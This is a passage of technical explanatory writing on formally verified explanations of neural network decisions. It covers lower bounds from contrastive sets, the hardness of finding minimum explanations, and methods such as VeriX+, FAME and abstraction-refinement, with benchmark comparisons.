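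However, a network can be sensitive to small changes in its input without having long explanations. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change the network's decision. If the alteration touches all 784 pixels of a digit image, the contrastive set it reveals contains all 784, and any one pixel hits that set. This adversarial example therefore shows only that the explanation can't be empty. Explanations are long when there are many small contrastive sets, or so many overlapping ones that any short list of pixels misses at least one.

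Contrastive sets that share no features give a lower bound on the size of an explanation. The explanation must include at least one feature from each set, so 20 such sets mean at least 20 features. This bound can be far below the true minimum. In the hundred-vote example with $t = 90$, each minimal contrastive set has 11 votes, so at most nine can fit into 100 votes without overlapping. This gives a bound of nine, although the smallest explanation has 90 votes.

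For functions of yes/no features, the gap is limited if we look at all inputs together. Let $L$ be the length of the longest minimum explanation that any input has, and let $B$ be the largest number of non-overlapping contrastive sets that any input has. Ben-David and colleagues list the known relationship

$$B \le L \le B^2.$$

A function of this kind can have long minimum explanations only if there are many separate ways to change its decision on some input. For example, if one input has a minimum explanation of 400 features, then some input, perhaps a different one, has at least 20 separate ways to change its decision.

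Images of digits show where some of the small changes lie. In the first experiments on neural networks, Ignatiev and colleagues noticed that none of the explanations they displayed for a handwritten 1 followed the shape of the digit. The networks had to tell 1 from 3, and the strokes of a 1 often lie inside the area that a 3 covers, so they don't rule out a 3. The explanation also has to include dark background pixels beside the 1, where a 3 would have ink. A network that reads all ten digits has nine alternatives to rule out, so its explanation has to include at least one pixel from every contrastive set that leads to any of them. The shortest explanation of "1 and no other digit" is therefore at least as long as that of "1 rather than 3".

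On large photographs, a proved explanation could cover most of the image, because it has to keep nearly every pixel that can't be proved safe to change. Boumazouza and colleagues report that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even networks trained to resist small changes may have provably safe regions of only a few pixels.

### A lower bound for real networks

We need a lower bound on the minimum explanation size to tell whether a 300-pixel explanation is long because of the network or because of a poor search. The exact method of Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) keeps a list of the contrastive sets found so far. It computes a smallest set of features that includes at least one feature from every contrastive set on the list, then uses the verifier to check whether this set is sufficient. If it is, it is a minimum explanation, because every sufficient set must also include a feature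 from each of those contrastive sets. Otherwise, the counterexample provides another contrastive set to add to the list, and the method repeats.

This method is infeasible when the evidence is spread over many inputs. In the hundred-vote example with $t = 90$, it can stop only when every set of 89 votes misses at least one contrastive set on its list. A set of 89 votes leaves out 11, and the only contrastive set it misses is those 11 votes. The list must therefore contain every set of 11 votes, about 142 trillion in all. The deletion procedure finds a 90-vote explanation in 100 queries, but it doesn't prove that no shorter one exists.

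Bassan and Katz settled for a bound that uses only the smallest contrastive sets. Their program looks for single pixels that can change the decision, and then for pairs of the remaining pixels that can change it together. An explanation has to contain all of the single pixels and at least one pixel from each pair. If we draw each pixel as a dot and each pair as a line between two dots, the second requirement asks for a set of dots that touches every line, which mathematicians call a vertex cover. The pairs involve none of the single pixels, so the two numbers add up:

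$$\text{number of single pixels} + \text{size of the smallest vertex cover of the pairs} \ \le\ \text{length of the minimum explanation}.$$

Suppose the classifier in the five-feature example required 8 points instead of 4. The application scores 10, so losing 3 points is enough for rejection. Feature a is worth 4 points and can change the decision alone. Among the other features, the pairs that can change it are {b,c}, {b,d}, {b,e}, {c,d} and {c,e}, and each contains b or c. The bound is therefore $1 + 2 = 3$, and {a,b,c}, with exactly 8 points, is a sufficient explanation with three features. With the original threshold of 4, no contrastive set has one or two features, so the bound is 0, although the minimum explanation has one feature.

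The hundred-vote example shows how abruptly the bound can fail.

| Votes required | Length of the minimum explanation | Size of each minimal contrastive set | Bound from singles and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 99 | 99 | 2 | 99 |
| 98 | 98 | 3 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 11 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 91 | 0 |

Larger contrastive sets would improve the bound but take far more queries, since an image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples. Queries about one or two pixels are fairly quick because all the other pixels stay fixed, which leaves the verifier little to search. Finding the smallest vertex cover can also be slow, so Bassan and Katz used a standard shortcut. It picks a line, takes both of its dots, discards every line that touches either dot, and repeats until no lines are left. If it picks $k$ lines, those lines share no dots, so any cover needs at least $k$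 dots. The shortcut's own cover has $2k$ dots, so the smallest cover has between $k$ and $2k$.

Bassan and Katz tested the method on two small networks. One classified handwritten digits from MNIST and the other classified pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, both standard collections of 28 by 28 pixel images. Each network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, and 10 outputs. The digit network classified 96.6 per cent of images correctly, and the clothing network 87.6 per cent. For each network, the researchers chose the 100 images for which the scores of the top two classes were closest. They argued that explanations are most useful when a decision is unclear, and noted that such explanations also tend to be larger.

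The program spent up to an hour on each image, shortening an explanation while raising the lower bound. The final explanation was on average 1.61 times the lower bound for the digits and 1.19 times for the clothing (a table in the paper's appendix gives 1.23). A ratio of 1.61 means that for an explanation of 161 pixels, the program had proved that at least 100 are needed. Only 16 per cent of the runs on digits finished within the hour. In the others the explanation might still have shrunk, so the true gap may be smaller.

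For these images, then, most of the explanation's length came from the network, and no search could have removed it. The result is several years old, and each network had only about 24,000 weights. The images also favoured the method because they were classified by a narrow margin, and changing one or two pixels is most likely to overturn such decisions. For a confident decision, the bound could be close to zero, as in the last row of the table, and would not show whether the explanation is too long.

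### Length that does not come from the network

An explanation can be longer than necessary because of how a program computed it, for example the order in which it tried the features. For a network that classifies traffic signs, Wu and colleagues cut the average explanation from 569 to 356 pixels by changing only this order, so an average of at least 213 pixels were avoidable. For one of their digit networks, the same change reduced the average only from 187 to 180. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) speculate that the digit explanations were already close to the minimum, in an earlier version of the work titled *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Confirming this would require a lower bound, because failing to find a shorter explanation doesn't prove that none exists.

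An explanation also grows when the verifier fails to prove something true, because the program keeps any feature it can't prove safe to free. Counting these failures gives a limit on the added length. Suppose an explanation has 200 pixels, and the verifier found a counterexample for 170 of them and gave no answer for the other 30. Each of the 170 remains necessary as long as the pixels outside the explanation stay free, so any minimal explanation inside this set has between 170 and 200 pixels. In the worst case, the verifier's estimates are so loose that they can't confirm the decision even for the unaltered image. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that no feature can then be freed, so the explanation is the whole input, whatever the network does.

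An explanation can also be long because the perturbation region contains inputs that never occur. Suppose the 100 votes come from 50 couples who always vote alike, and acceptance takes 90 "yes" votes. An explanation that has to hold for every combination of votes needs 90 items. If it only has to hold for combinations in which couples agree, one vote from each of 45 couples is enough, because each fixed vote also settles the partner's. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, though less tightly linked than these couples, and a region that lets each pixel vary independently ignores this. If many of the counterexamples that force pixels into the explanation look like static, part of the explanation's length comes from the choice of region.

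These causes can overlap, and a pixel count alone isn't enough to tell them apart. If an explanation contains 400 pixels, the decision might depend on most of the image, or the program might have missed a 100-pixel explanation.

### Length as a warning sign

An explanation's length is informative when it does come from the network. The digit network had longer explanations for wrong decisions than for correct ones, and even longer explanations for images that Wu and colleagues had altered to mislead a classifier. The table gives the averages.

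| Images | Correct decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 177 pixels | 399 pixels |
| Digits altered to mislead | 466 pixels | 562 pixels |

The formula for close decisions suggests that narrow margins could be the reason. If wrong decisions and decisions on altered images tend to have narrow margins, fewer pixels can vary before the predicted digit changes, so more have to stay fixed. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

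They measured how well explanation size separates foreign images from digits using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of foreign images whose explanations exceed a size limit against the share of digits whose explanations do, for every possible limit. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image has a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit, counting a tie as half. With 300 digits and 300 small photographs, there are 90,000 pairs, so the score of 93 per cent means that the photograph had the larger explanation in about 83,700 of them. For traffic signs, which scored 98 per cent, the figure is about 88,200.

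False alarms could be a serious problem when using explanation size to spot wrong decisions, and a high AUROC alone isn't enough to work out how many to expect or where to set the limit. In the 2024 version, Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise errors from explanation size and the network's confidence. On test images drawn from equal numbers of correct and wrong decisions, it was right 82 per cent of the time for digits and 73 per cent for traffic signs. But the digit network makes only about 62 errors per 1,000 ordinary images. If the classifier were right 82 per cent of the time on both kinds of decision, it would flag about 51 of these errors along with 169 correct decisions, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be false.

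Explanation size also takes much longer to compute than confidence, which the network produces whenever it classifies an image. For the digit network used in the test with foreign images, an explanation took more than 40 seconds on average. Wu and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate a use of formal explanations and weren't trying to outperform the best methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

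Even so, the results are a reason not to make every explanation short. Removing pixels that were included only because they were tested in a poor order or the verifier was weak loses nothing, and it should make the explanation's size a better guide to the network's behaviour. But cutting every explanation off at 20 pixels would be a mistake. If a decision depends on 400 pixels, a list of 20 would not guarantee it, and the reader could not tell from the list's length that the decision depends on more.

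Changing the network may make its decisions harder to overturn, and shorter explanations would then be accurate. A longer explanation can still warn readers that a decision is wrong. Wu and colleagues also trained a version of the digit network on deliberately altered images, and its explanations of ordinary digits were shorter for both correct and wrong decisions. They averaged 128 pixels when the network was right and 311 when it was wrong, a slightly larger ratio than for the original network.

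## Finding smaller explanations without weakening the guarantee

If an explanation is longer than necessary because of a poor search, a better search can shorten it while the verifier still proves the full guarantee. Ideally, the search would find the minimum explanation, but no practical method does this for neural networks in general. Researchers instead compute minimal explanations and try to steer the search towards short ones.

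### Why the minimum is out of reach

The deletion procedure makes one verifier call per feature, so it needs 784 calls to find a minimal explanation for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. To find the smallest possible explanation, a program has to rule out every smaller set of pixels, including sets that share no pixels with the explanation it has already found. The image has about $10^{236}$ sets of pixels.

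Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved how hard this task is. They turned it into a yes/no question: does the decision have a sufficient explanation with at most $k$ features? In symbols, the question is whether

$$\exists S \text{ with } |S| \le k:\quad \forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

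For neural networks with ReLU layers, this question is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which means that it is at least as hard as every other problem on that level. The hierarchy sorts problems by how many alternating layers of "there is" and "for all" it takes to state them. A sudoku has one layer, because the problem is whether there is a way to fill in the grid, and anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. The question about explanations has two, because a proposed set $S$ must work for all inputs that share its values. The verifier has to prove that none of these inputs changes the decision, which is already hard by itself.

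If the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are distinct, as most computer scientists believe, no fast program can find the smallest explanation for every network, even if every call to the verifier were instant. The same verifier would make it easy to find a minimal explanation, one from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, because that takes only one call per feature.

The smallest explanation is easier to find for simpler classifiers. A perceptron is a network without hidden layers that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Barceló and colleagues give a fast method for perceptrons that ranks the features by how much each contributes to the decision and tests whether the top $k$ are sufficient. The five-feature classifier is a perceptron, and the method finds {a} at once because a contributes the most points. For decision trees, the problem is already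 NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions, like those of a sudoku, are quick to check. In a network with hidden layers, the contribution of one pixel depends on the values of the others, so no single ranking is right for every combination.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Some networks are very hard to explain because networks can imitate any logical formula, but a network trained on photographs could be easier. Barceló and colleagues name the focus on worst cases as a limitation. Still, there is little hope in practice, since no search for a minimum explanation finished in the first experiments on digit images, even for networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons.

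The theorem also limits how much a program can gain by choosing the order of features well. The deletion procedure will reach any given minimum explanation if it first tries all the features outside that explanation, because it can free every one of those and then none of the rest. Finding the best order is therefore as hard as finding a minimum explanation, so programs have to guess a good order.

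### Trying the least influential pixels first

VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, ranks pixels by changing one at a time, either setting it to zero or reversing its brightness, and measuring how much the network's confidence changes. It then tries the pixels with the least effect first. But the guarantee usually covers much smaller changes, such as 5 per cent of the brightness range, and a pixel's effect when it turns from white to black may be a poor guide to its effect under such small changes.

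VeriX+ ranks the pixels by bound propagation instead. It lets each pixel in turn vary by up to $\epsilon$, holds the others at their present values, and computes a guaranteed lower limit on the predicted class's score. A high limit means that changing the pixel cannot lower the score much, so VeriX+ tries to free the pixels with the highest limits first. Freeing these pixels reduces the predicted class's lead only slightly, so more pixels can be freed. The order had the same effect in the five-feature example, where starting with e and d led to {a} and starting with a led to {c,d,e}.

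Wu and colleagues combined the new order with two techniques that save time without changing the explanation.

- Binary search tests a whole batch of pixels in one verifier call. If the batch passes, the program frees all of it. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tests the halves.
- Confidence ranking changes how the program makes each check. To prove that a digit stays a 7, the verifier has to rule out nine other digits one by one. VeriX+ starts with the digits that the network considers most likely, because these are most likely to produce a counterexample, and a single counterexample ends the check.

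In the five-feature example, with the order e, d, c, b, a, binary search first frees e, d and c together, because the score cannot fall below 6. It then tests b and a together, and when that fails, it frees b and keeps a. That takes four calls instead of five, and the result is still {a}. Testing in batches can't change the result, because the features in any batch that passes would also have passed one at a time. If nearly every feature has to stay, binary search spends extra calls on batches that fail. The worst case for 784 pixels is 1,295 calls by Wu and colleagues' formula.

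A third technique, QuickXplain, can change both the running time and the length of the explanation. It also splits the features into halves, but if the first half fails, it tests the second half before going any deeper. If the second half passes, QuickXplain frees all of it and returns to the first half with those features already free, so it adjusts the order as it goes.

The table gives average explanation lengths in pixels, or in tokens for the film reviews, with the average time per explanation in brackets. The taxiing network uses a camera image to estimate how far an aircraft is from the middle of the taxiway. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, while convolutional networks scan the image with small filters.

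| Network | VeriX order, one feature at a time | VeriX+ order, binary search | VeriX+ order, QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 186.7 (92 s) | 179.5 (28 s) | 179.0 (32 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 105.7 (439 s) | 100.8 (42 s) | 100.6 (47 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529.4 (615 s) | 333.6 (150 s) | 333.4 (196 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569.0 (1,898 s) | 355.8 (251 s) | 355.3 (330 s) |
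| Small photographs, fully connected | 588.9 (438 s) | 465.8 (239 s) | 465.7 (317 s) |
| Small photographs, convolutional | 664.8 (1,617 s) | 553.5 (371 s) | 552.8 (482 s) |
| Aircraft taxiing, transformer | 150.2 (749 s) | 91.2 (378 s) | 91.0 (405 s) |
| Film reviews, transformer | 20.0 (161 s) | 15.0 (37 s) | 15.0 (42 s) |

Almost all of the reduction in length comes from the order in which pixels are checked. The VeriX+ order shortened explanations by 37 per cent for the convolutional traffic-sign network but by only 4 to 5 per cent for the digit networks. QuickXplain helps when the order is poor. For the fully connected traffic-sign network, it shortened explanations from 529.4 to 485.0 pixels with the VeriX order, but with the VeriX+ order it removed only 0.2 more pixels and took about 46 seconds longer.

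The other two techniques, confidence ranking and binary search, account for most of the time saved. With the VeriX order on the convolutional digit network, confidence ranking cut the average time from 439 to 399 seconds, and binary search cut it further to 46. The average explanation size stayed at 105.7 pixels.

The averages for film reviews exclude explanations of 50 tokens or more, so they don't show how much the new order helps with the reviews that are hardest to explain briefly.

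De Palma and Urban criticize the VeriX+ ranking because the predicted class can keep a high score and still lose if another class's score rises. Their program, FaVeX, ranks pixels by the lower limit on the predicted class's lead over the class with the next-highest score. On a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons that classifies small photographs, this reduced the average explanation from 223 pixels to 204. On handwritten digits, the VeriX+ ranking gave shorter explanations, with 77 pixels compared to 83 or 102 for FaVeX, depending on how it computed the limits.

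FaVeX is also much faster on small networks. It starts each new search for a counterexample from the closest thing to one it has found so far and varies only the newly freed pixel. For traffic signs on the 50-neuron network, an explanation took 688 seconds when pixels were tested one at a time, 477 seconds with binary search and 30 seconds with FaVeX. Explanations averaged 287 pixels with all three methods. On a much larger digit network, whose explanations cover more than half the image, binary search was slower than testing one pixel at a time. FaVeX avoids this slowdown by no longer testing pixels in batches once a single pixel has failed.

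### Freeing many pixels at once

These methods all still depend on the order in which they process the pixels. Testing every pixel separately and freeing all that pass would remove this dependence, but features that are safe to free one at a time can change the decision when freed together, as the five-feature example showed. A verifier that returns only yes or no gives the same result for a pixel that can cut the predicted class's lead by 3 points and one that can cut it by 0.01, so its answers don't show which pixels can be freed together.

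FAME, the program of Boumazouza and colleagues, adds up the costs. For each rival class $i$, bound propagation produces a weighted sum of the pixels that is never smaller than the rival's lead over the predicted class, for any input in the region. Let $b_i$ be the value of this sum for the unaltered image. It is negative if the bound shows that the rival is behind. Let $g_{ij}$ be the most that pixel $j$ can add to the sum. If the pixel may move by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction, $g_{ij}$ is $\epsilon$ times the size of the pixel's weight. The program can free a whole set of pixels $A$ if

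$$\Phi(A) = \max_{i}\Big(b_i + \sum_{j \in A} g_{ij}\Big) \le 0.$$

This condition is called a batch certificate. If it holds, no other class can score higher than the predicted class, even if every pixel in $A$ takes its most harmful value at once. The pixels outside $A$ are then a sufficient explanation.

The shortest explanation that the certificate allows comes from the largest such set:

$$\text{maximise } |A| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in A} g_{ij} \le -b_i \ \text{ for every rival } i.$$

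This is a knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as possible without exceeding a limit. There is one limit for each rival, and every pixel counts towards all of them. With one rival, the best solution is to take the pixels that use up the least of the limit first. With several rivals, a pixel can use up little of one limit and much of another, and the problem is NP-hard.

FAME therefore uses a greedy rule. For each pixel, it calculates the share of each rival's limit that the pixel would use, and it repeatedly takes the pixel whose largest share is smallest. In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, the limits are 10 for the first rival and 20 for the second.

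| Pixel | Cost for the first rival (limit 10) | Cost for the second rival (limit 20) | Largest share of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The rule frees pixel 3 first and then pixel 1, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing pixel 2 as well would raise the first rival's total to 12, above its limit, so pixel 2 stays in the explanation. The certificate allows any one or two of these pixels to be free, but not all three.

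The bounds get looser as more pixels vary. If the whole image may change, $b_i$ can be positive even for the unaltered image, and then the certificate frees no pixels. FAME avoids this by limiting how many pixels may vary at once. Suppose $b_i$ is +2 when all 784 pixels may vary, but −5 when at most ten may. If freeing each pixel adds 0.5 to this value, the program can free ten pixels under the tighter limit. This is safe because the tighter bounds cover every input that differs from the original only in those ten pixels.

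The program then computes new bounds for a region in which the ten free pixels and a limited number of others may vary, and looks for another batch to free. In each round it tries every possible limit and keeps the largest batch it finds. When it can't free another pixel under any limit, it tests the remaining pixels one at a time by bound propagation.

Repeating the rounds freed far more pixels on a residual network, a deeper type of network in which some connections skip layers. The network classified photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. One round freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476. Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of only 241 for the complete procedure, even though its final step can only free more pixels, so the two averages may cover different images. With either average, more than 500 pixels remain in the explanation. The complete verifier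 in VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four smaller networks. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation, with the time in brackets. "Exact" means a solver found the best solution to the knapsack problem in each round, and "greedy" means the program used the greedy rule.

| Method | Digits, fully connected | Digits, convolutional | Signs, fully connected | Signs, convolutional |
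|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ alone | 280.16 (13.87 s) | 159.78 (56.72 s) | 313.42 (56.18 s) | 338.28 (185.03 s) |
| FAME, one round, exact | 441.05 (4.4 s) | 181.24 (5.59 s) | 236.85 (9.68 s) | 372.66 (12.45 s) |
| FAME, one round, greedy | 448.37 (0.35 s) | 190.29 (0.51 s) | 243.18 (0.97 s) | 379.34 (1.35 s) |
| FAME, repeated rounds, exact | 229.73 (14.30 s) | 124.9 (12.35 s) | 331.84 (12.28 s) | 322.42 (17.63 s) |
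| FAME, repeated rounds, greedy | 225.14 (8.78 s) | 122.09 (5.6 s) | 332.74 (5.26 s) | 322.42 (7.42 s) |
| FAME, greedy, followed by VeriX+ | 224.41 (13.72 s) | 113.53 (33.75 s) | 332.66 (9.26 s) | 322.42 (138.12 s) |
| Pixels still undecided before the VeriX+ step | 44.21 | 104.09 | 11.93 | 219.57 |

In a single round, the greedy rule was about ten times faster than the exact solver, and its explanations were on average at most about nine pixels longer. FAME followed by VeriX+ gave explanations 16 to 56 pixels shorter than VeriX+ alone on three of the four networks. On the fourth, the fully connected network for traffic signs, the combination took a sixth of the time but gave longer explanations (332.66 pixels against 313.42). The paper's claim that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations is therefore too strong.

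Another oddity in the figures for that network is that one round left about 240 pixels in the explanation and repeated rounds left about 332, even though further rounds should only free more pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues don't explain this, so the results for that network are weak evidence for either method.

On the convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME took 7 seconds to find explanations that averaged 322 pixels, before any check that they were minimal. VeriX+ took 185 seconds to find minimal explanations, which averaged 338 pixels. An explanation that isn't minimal can be smaller than one that is. In the five-feature example, {a,b} is not minimal but is smaller than the minimal explanation {c,d,e}.

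### Minimal relative to the verifier

When FAME stops, its verifier can't prove that any further pixel is safe to free, though a stronger verifier might. As Boumazouza and colleagues put it, "minimality is relative to the verifier". An explanation that is minimal in this sense carries the full guarantee but may contain unnecessary pixels.

Adversarial attacks, which are quick searches for a small change that alters the decision, can be used to estimate how many pixels could still be removed from an explanation. If an attack succeeds after the program frees one more pixel, that pixel has to stay, and the program can keep all such pixels in one step. The number of pixels still undecided is an upper limit on how many must be removed to reach a minimal explanation inside the set.

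The last row of the table gives these upper limits, and the actual distances were much smaller. When VeriX+ tested the undecided pixels with its complete verifier, it removed an average of 0.73 pixels for the fully connected digit network and 8.56 for the convolutional digit network. For the traffic-sign networks, it removed an average of 0.08 pixels for the fully connected one and none for the convolutional one. Most of the pixels that FAME kept were therefore necessary, given the pixels it had already freed. Freeing a different set might have produced a shorter explanation.

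On larger networks, a complete verifier also runs out of time. De Palma and Urban computed explanations for convolutional networks with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, allowing 60 seconds per verifier call. The explanations kept an average of 452 of 784 pixels for digits and 731 of 1,024 for small photographs, and took about four hours per digit and seven per photograph. The verifier found no counterexamples, so it had not shown that any of the kept pixels was needed. Each average covers only three images.

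De Palma and Urban divide the explanation into pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample and pixels it left undecided. The ordinary procedure fixes an undecided pixel at its present value for the rest of the search, but theirs lets it vary in later calls to the verifier, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the large digit network, the average explanation grew slightly to 457 pixels, but 207 of them now had a counterexample, and the time fell to 74 minutes. On photographs, 467 of 733 pixels had a counterexample.

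A counterexample found in this way does not prove that every explanation must include the input being tested. In the breast tumour example from the first section, the ordinary procedure kept the sixth, seventh and ninth measurements. The new procedure lets the undecided seventh measurement vary and finds counterexamples for the eighth and ninth, so it keeps the sixth to the ninth. But the ordinary procedure had already proved that the eighth is unnecessary as long as the seventh stays fixed. The 207 digit pixels are therefore likely to matter to the decision, but an explanation could contain fewer than 207 pixels.

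The division gives readers a shorter list to look at first. De Palma and Urban show a digit for which the full explanation covers a large part of the image, while the pixels with counterexamples cover a small part and suggest how one digit could turn into another. Those pixels alone provide a useful hint, but the guarantee also requires the undecided pixels.

### Explaining a smaller network first

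If verifier calls on the full network take too long, a program can make most of them on a smaller one. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) build the smaller network by merging neurons that behave alike within the perturbation region. For example, many sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, may output almost exactly 1 for every input in the region. The program replaces them with a range that contains all their possible outputs.

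The reduced network returns a range for each class instead of a single score, and the original network's scores always lie within these ranges. If the predicted class's range lies entirely above the ranges of all other classes, the set of pixels is sufficient for the original network too.

If the ranges overlap, the program runs the apparent counterexample through the original network. If the network's decision changes, the pixel has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise the overlap may come only from the merging, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 per cent of the neurons and adds 10 per cent at a time. This technique is called abstraction and refinement. Abstraction makes the network smaller and less precise, and refinement restores some of the detail.

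Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes. It scores 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, so it chooses class 2. (The example simplifies the merging step.)

| Network | Features held fixed | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three neurons merged | 2 and 3 | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Sufficient |
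| All three neurons merged | 3 | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | Undecided |
| Two neurons merged | 3 | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Sufficient |

The smallest network is enough to prove that features 2 and 3 are together sufficient. Proving that feature 3 is sufficient by itself requires the slightly larger network. In general, the explanation shrinks as the network grows, and a user who stops early still has an explanation with the full guarantee.

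Bassan and colleagues compared the method with the deletion procedure on the full network, with the same time limit for both.

| Images | Time limit | Deletion on the full network | Abstraction and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 s | 408.7 pixels | 204.4 pixels |
| Small photographs | 1,000 s | 448.7 pixels | 308.2 pixels |
| Traffic signs | 10,000 s | 502.4 pixels | 230.6 pixels |

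These reductions occur only because of the time limit. Bassan and colleagues prove that, with enough time, their abstraction and refinement method reaches the same explanation as the deletion procedure if both test the features in the same order. When time ran out, the deletion procedure had not yet tested many of the pixels, and untested pixels count as part of the explanation. With no limit, abstraction and refinement finished sooner than the deletion procedure, by 41 per cent on digits, 36 per cent on photographs and 56 per cent on traffic signs. On a small medical language network, where neither method ran out of time, both gave explanations averaging 6.67 features.

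The gain also depends on starting with a small network and enlarging it during the search. When the researchers kept the share of neurons fixed for images of digits, the average explanation at the time limit had 507 pixels with 10 per cent of the neurons, 286 with 50 per cent and 373 with 90 per cent. The smallest network was too imprecise to remove many pixels from the explanation, and the largest was too slow to test them all. Enlarging the network gradually avoids both problems.

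The same paper shows why verification is worth the effort. Anchors, a popular program that also looks for sufficient sets of features but relies on random samples, took about a second or less per image, but a verifier confirmed that the sets it found were sufficient for only 25 per cent of the digits, 17 per cent of the traffic signs and 3 per cent of the photographs.

### How much length remains

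Part of the remaining length may come from the order in which pixels are tested. De Palma and Urban tried four orders on the traffic-sign network with two layers of 50 neurons. The VeriX order gave explanations of 852 pixels on average, while the three orders based on bound propagation gave 290, 287 and 287. This close agreement suggests little is left to gain from reordering on this network, but those three orders use similar information, so a different order might still give a shorter explanation. Lower bounds from contrastive sets would be better evidence. For small networks that classify digits and clothing, they have shown that most of the length was unavoidable.

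On the large networks, the size of an explanation depends on the order in which pixels are tested, and the verifier also limits how small it can get. For digits, the best of the four orders kept an average of 429 of 784 pixels, and the worst kept 552. For photographs, the best kept 729 of 1,024. With a stronger verifier, many of the undecided pixels might be dropped, but nobody knows how many.

Search alone can therefore shorten an explanation considerably but still leave it long. It reduces explanations for film reviews to about 15 tokens, at least for the reviews that Wu and colleagues included, and explanations for digits on the smallest networks to between 70 and 180 pixels. Explanations for traffic signs and photographs still run to hundreds of pixels with all of these methods.

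## Shorter explanations with weaker guarantees

Researchers can get much shorter explanations of the same network in terms of the same pixels only by weakening the guarantee. An explanation can cover fewer inputs, or it can allow a small chance that the decision changes.

### Covering only nearby inputs

Programs such as VeriX+ and FAME already cover fewer inputs, because their perturbation regions limit how far the free features may move. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* allows several measures of distance. Its region around the input $v$ contains every input $x$ with $\|x - v\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $p$ determines how we measure distance. With $p = \infty$, the usual choice for images, $\epsilon$ limits the change in each feature separately. With $p = 1$ it limits the sum of the changes, and with $p = 0$ it limits how many features change.

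In the paper's example, a classifier reads three numbers and returns class 1 if the first is between 0 and 2 and four times the first is at least the sum of the other two. The input (1, 1, 1) gets class 1. If the numbers that aren't fixed can take any value, all three have to be fixed to guarantee that class. If the changes may add up to at most 1, fixing the first number is enough, because the other two can't add up to more than 3, which is below the limit of 4. The measure of distance also matters. If the changes may add up to at most 2, fixing the first number is still enough. But if each number may change by up to 2, the other two can reach 3 each, so one of them has to be fixed too.

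A set that is sufficient for a wide region is also sufficient for any narrower region inside it, so the minimum explanation never gets shorter as $\epsilon$ grows. In the hundred-vote example, suppose each vote is a number currently equal to 1, and acceptance requires a total of at least 90. If each free vote may fall to $1 - \epsilon$, at most $10/\epsilon$ votes can be free.

| $\epsilon$ | Votes that can be free | Length of the minimum explanation |
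|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 |

The length is very sensitive to $\epsilon$ near 0.1 and hardly changes near 1. The number of minimal explanations changes less regularly and can fall as $\epsilon$ grows. In this example, it falls from about $10^{29}$ at $\epsilon = 0.2$ to about 17 trillion at $\epsilon = 1$. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* states that the number never falls as $\epsilon$ grows, but proves only that a contrastive set remains contrastive as $\epsilon$ grows.

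Explanations of real classifiers grow in the same way. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports a test on tabular heart disease data, using neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each take only a few features as input. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the explanations contained 29.1 per cent of the features on average. When each continuous feature could take any value in its training-data range, they contained 61.2 per cent, and the average time per explanation rose from 131 to 303 seconds.

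The other reason for limiting the distance is to compute explanations faster. Marques-Silva describes this as a trade-off: the explanations are no longer globally valid, but existing tools for finding adversarial examples can compute them.

### The choice of distance

The researcher who runs the program has to choose $\epsilon$, because the network doesn't determine it, and the choice strongly affects the explanation's length. If the inputs are camera pictures, the researcher could measure the noise in them and set $\epsilon$ just above that. The guarantee would then cover noise, but not a scratch on the lens or an extra pen stroke. A single distance makes little sense for a loan application, because income and years of employment have no common unit.

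For text, researchers can base the region on real alternative words. A network that processes text represents each word as a list of numbers. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) compares regions of size $\epsilon$ around each word's numbers with regions built from the $k$ words nearest to it. A reader can judge more easily whether ten similar words are a sensible set of alternatives than whether 0.05 is a sensible distance. Researchers still have to choose $k$, though, and raising either $k$ or $\epsilon$ made the explanations longer. For some values of $\epsilon$, the verifier ran out of time and the program returned no explanation.

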